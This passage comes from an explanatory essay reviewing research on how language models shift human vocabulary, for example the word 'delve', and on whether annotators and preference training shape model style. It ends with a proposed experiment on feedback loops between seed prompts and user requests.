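A model could also influence later prompts by changing how people write and talk. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) examined more than 200,000 articles a year from the publisher MDPI and found that the share containing the word "underscores" rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025.

Writing has also become more uniform. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues measured how much the complexity of writing varied among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025). The variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, though it had already been falling among the abstracts. When the researchers had language models polish older texts, the variation shrank by 21% to 50%, while the meaning stayed nearly the same.

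In both studies, a model may have written the words itself, so the studies don't show that people had changed their own vocabulary. Unscripted speech is better evidence. For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended with data up to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as spontaneous. They found the words ChatGPT favors by having it edit older texts. For each of these words, they combined words that ChatGPT does not favor into a comparison series that had followed the same trend in use before ChatGPT's release. The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its comparison series.

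| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Mixed sample of all subjects | +9% | −35% |

The increases in education and in the mixed sample could be due to chance. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. Use of "delve" later fell, after the press and social media had made it known as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models had begun to use it less. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their expected level. An influence on human language can therefore reverse, at least when people notice it.

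Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 native English speakers played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed a pattern in its vocabulary. The effect was about as large as in studies of conversations between people, so it isn't peculiar to AI. The researchers tested the participants only minutes after the game and didn't measure whether the words turned up in their next prompts.

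*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also studied unscripted speech and found a smaller effect. Most words associated with AI became moderately more common, but the rise in "delve" was not significant. The study suggests that models may amplify changes already under way, and that proof would require tracking individual speakers and how much AI-written text they encounter.

If models do change how people speak and write, the resulting text can enter the pretraining data of later models. A stylistic habit could then pass from one model to the next without any user asking for it.

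### The dispute over "delve"

One popular explanation for "delve" is that it came from the people who produced the training data. In 2024, the journalist Alex Hern argued in *The Guardian* that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that African workers had passed it on through the example inputs and outputs they wrote for AI companies. The evidence for this is mixed, but if it is true, a small group of writers left an imprint that passed through a model to podcast guests around the world.

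*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) found some evidence that models pick up the English of the people who annotate their training data. Scale AI closed its annotation platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, so Nigerians probably worked on the first model and not the second. Chooi compared pairs of adjacent words in the models' answers with samples of Nigerian and American English. The two pretrained models were about equally close to each variety. After the later training stages, Llama 2 had moved toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. Llama 2 also avoided contractions such as "it's", as formal Nigerian English does.

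The counts for "delve" itself are too small to settle the question. The word appeared 5 times in about 400,000 word pairs of Nigerian English and 22 times in 7 million of American English, so it was about four times as common in the Nigerian sample. Later training raised the count from 1 to 7 in Llama 2's answers and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1's, so Llama 3.1 used the word more even though it probably had no Nigerian annotators. Meta's use of Scale AI's workers is also an inference, and the two models differ in their SFT data.

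Studies of larger collections of text have not found that the words ChatGPT overuses are especially common in Nigerian English. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and that had recently surged in scientific abstracts. It found no variety of English in which these words were especially common, though its samples had only about a million words per variety. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) checked "delve into" in a large collection of online news. The phrase was most frequent in several Asian varieties, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. News isn't business English, so this does not fully refute Hern's claim. Ugwuanyi also objects that the claim encourages people to treat ordinary African writing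 as a sign of AI.

The workers' judgments may matter more than their own vocabulary. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared a pretrained Llama 3.2 model with its finished version to find words that the later training had made more frequent. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, nine in ten of them from Africa, to choose between paired versions of abstracts, one with many of these words and one with few. After careless participants were excluded, the rest chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Even this slight preference could change a model when training applies it many thousands of times.

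The experiment doesn't show that dialect was the reason. It had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, and the participants' youth or a habit of skimming for impressive words could explain the result equally well. The researchers also removed every abstract containing "delve", because people had become suspicious of the word. If preferences like these are the cause, "delve" spread through the grading of answers, not through seed prompts.

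### The connection nobody has tested

None of these studies traces a feature of seed prompts through a model and into its users' requests. The closest ones each cover only part of that process. Chooi's comparison examines the link between annotators and a model's style, and Jahani and colleagues' experiment examines how a model affects people's prompts.

A company with many users could test whether seed prompts affect what users later ask for. It would train two versions of a model on seed prompts that differ in one unusual feature, such as whether each request states a deadline. Users never see the seed prompts, so the feature could reach them only through the model's behavior, perhaps because one version gives better answers when it has a deadline. The company would randomly assign new users to the versions and count deadlines in the requests they typed, excluding any suggestions they tapped.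 It would then retrain each version on its own users' requests. If the difference grew with each round, the seed prompts would be shaping what users ask for, and if it shrank, real use would be correcting the seed prompts' influence.
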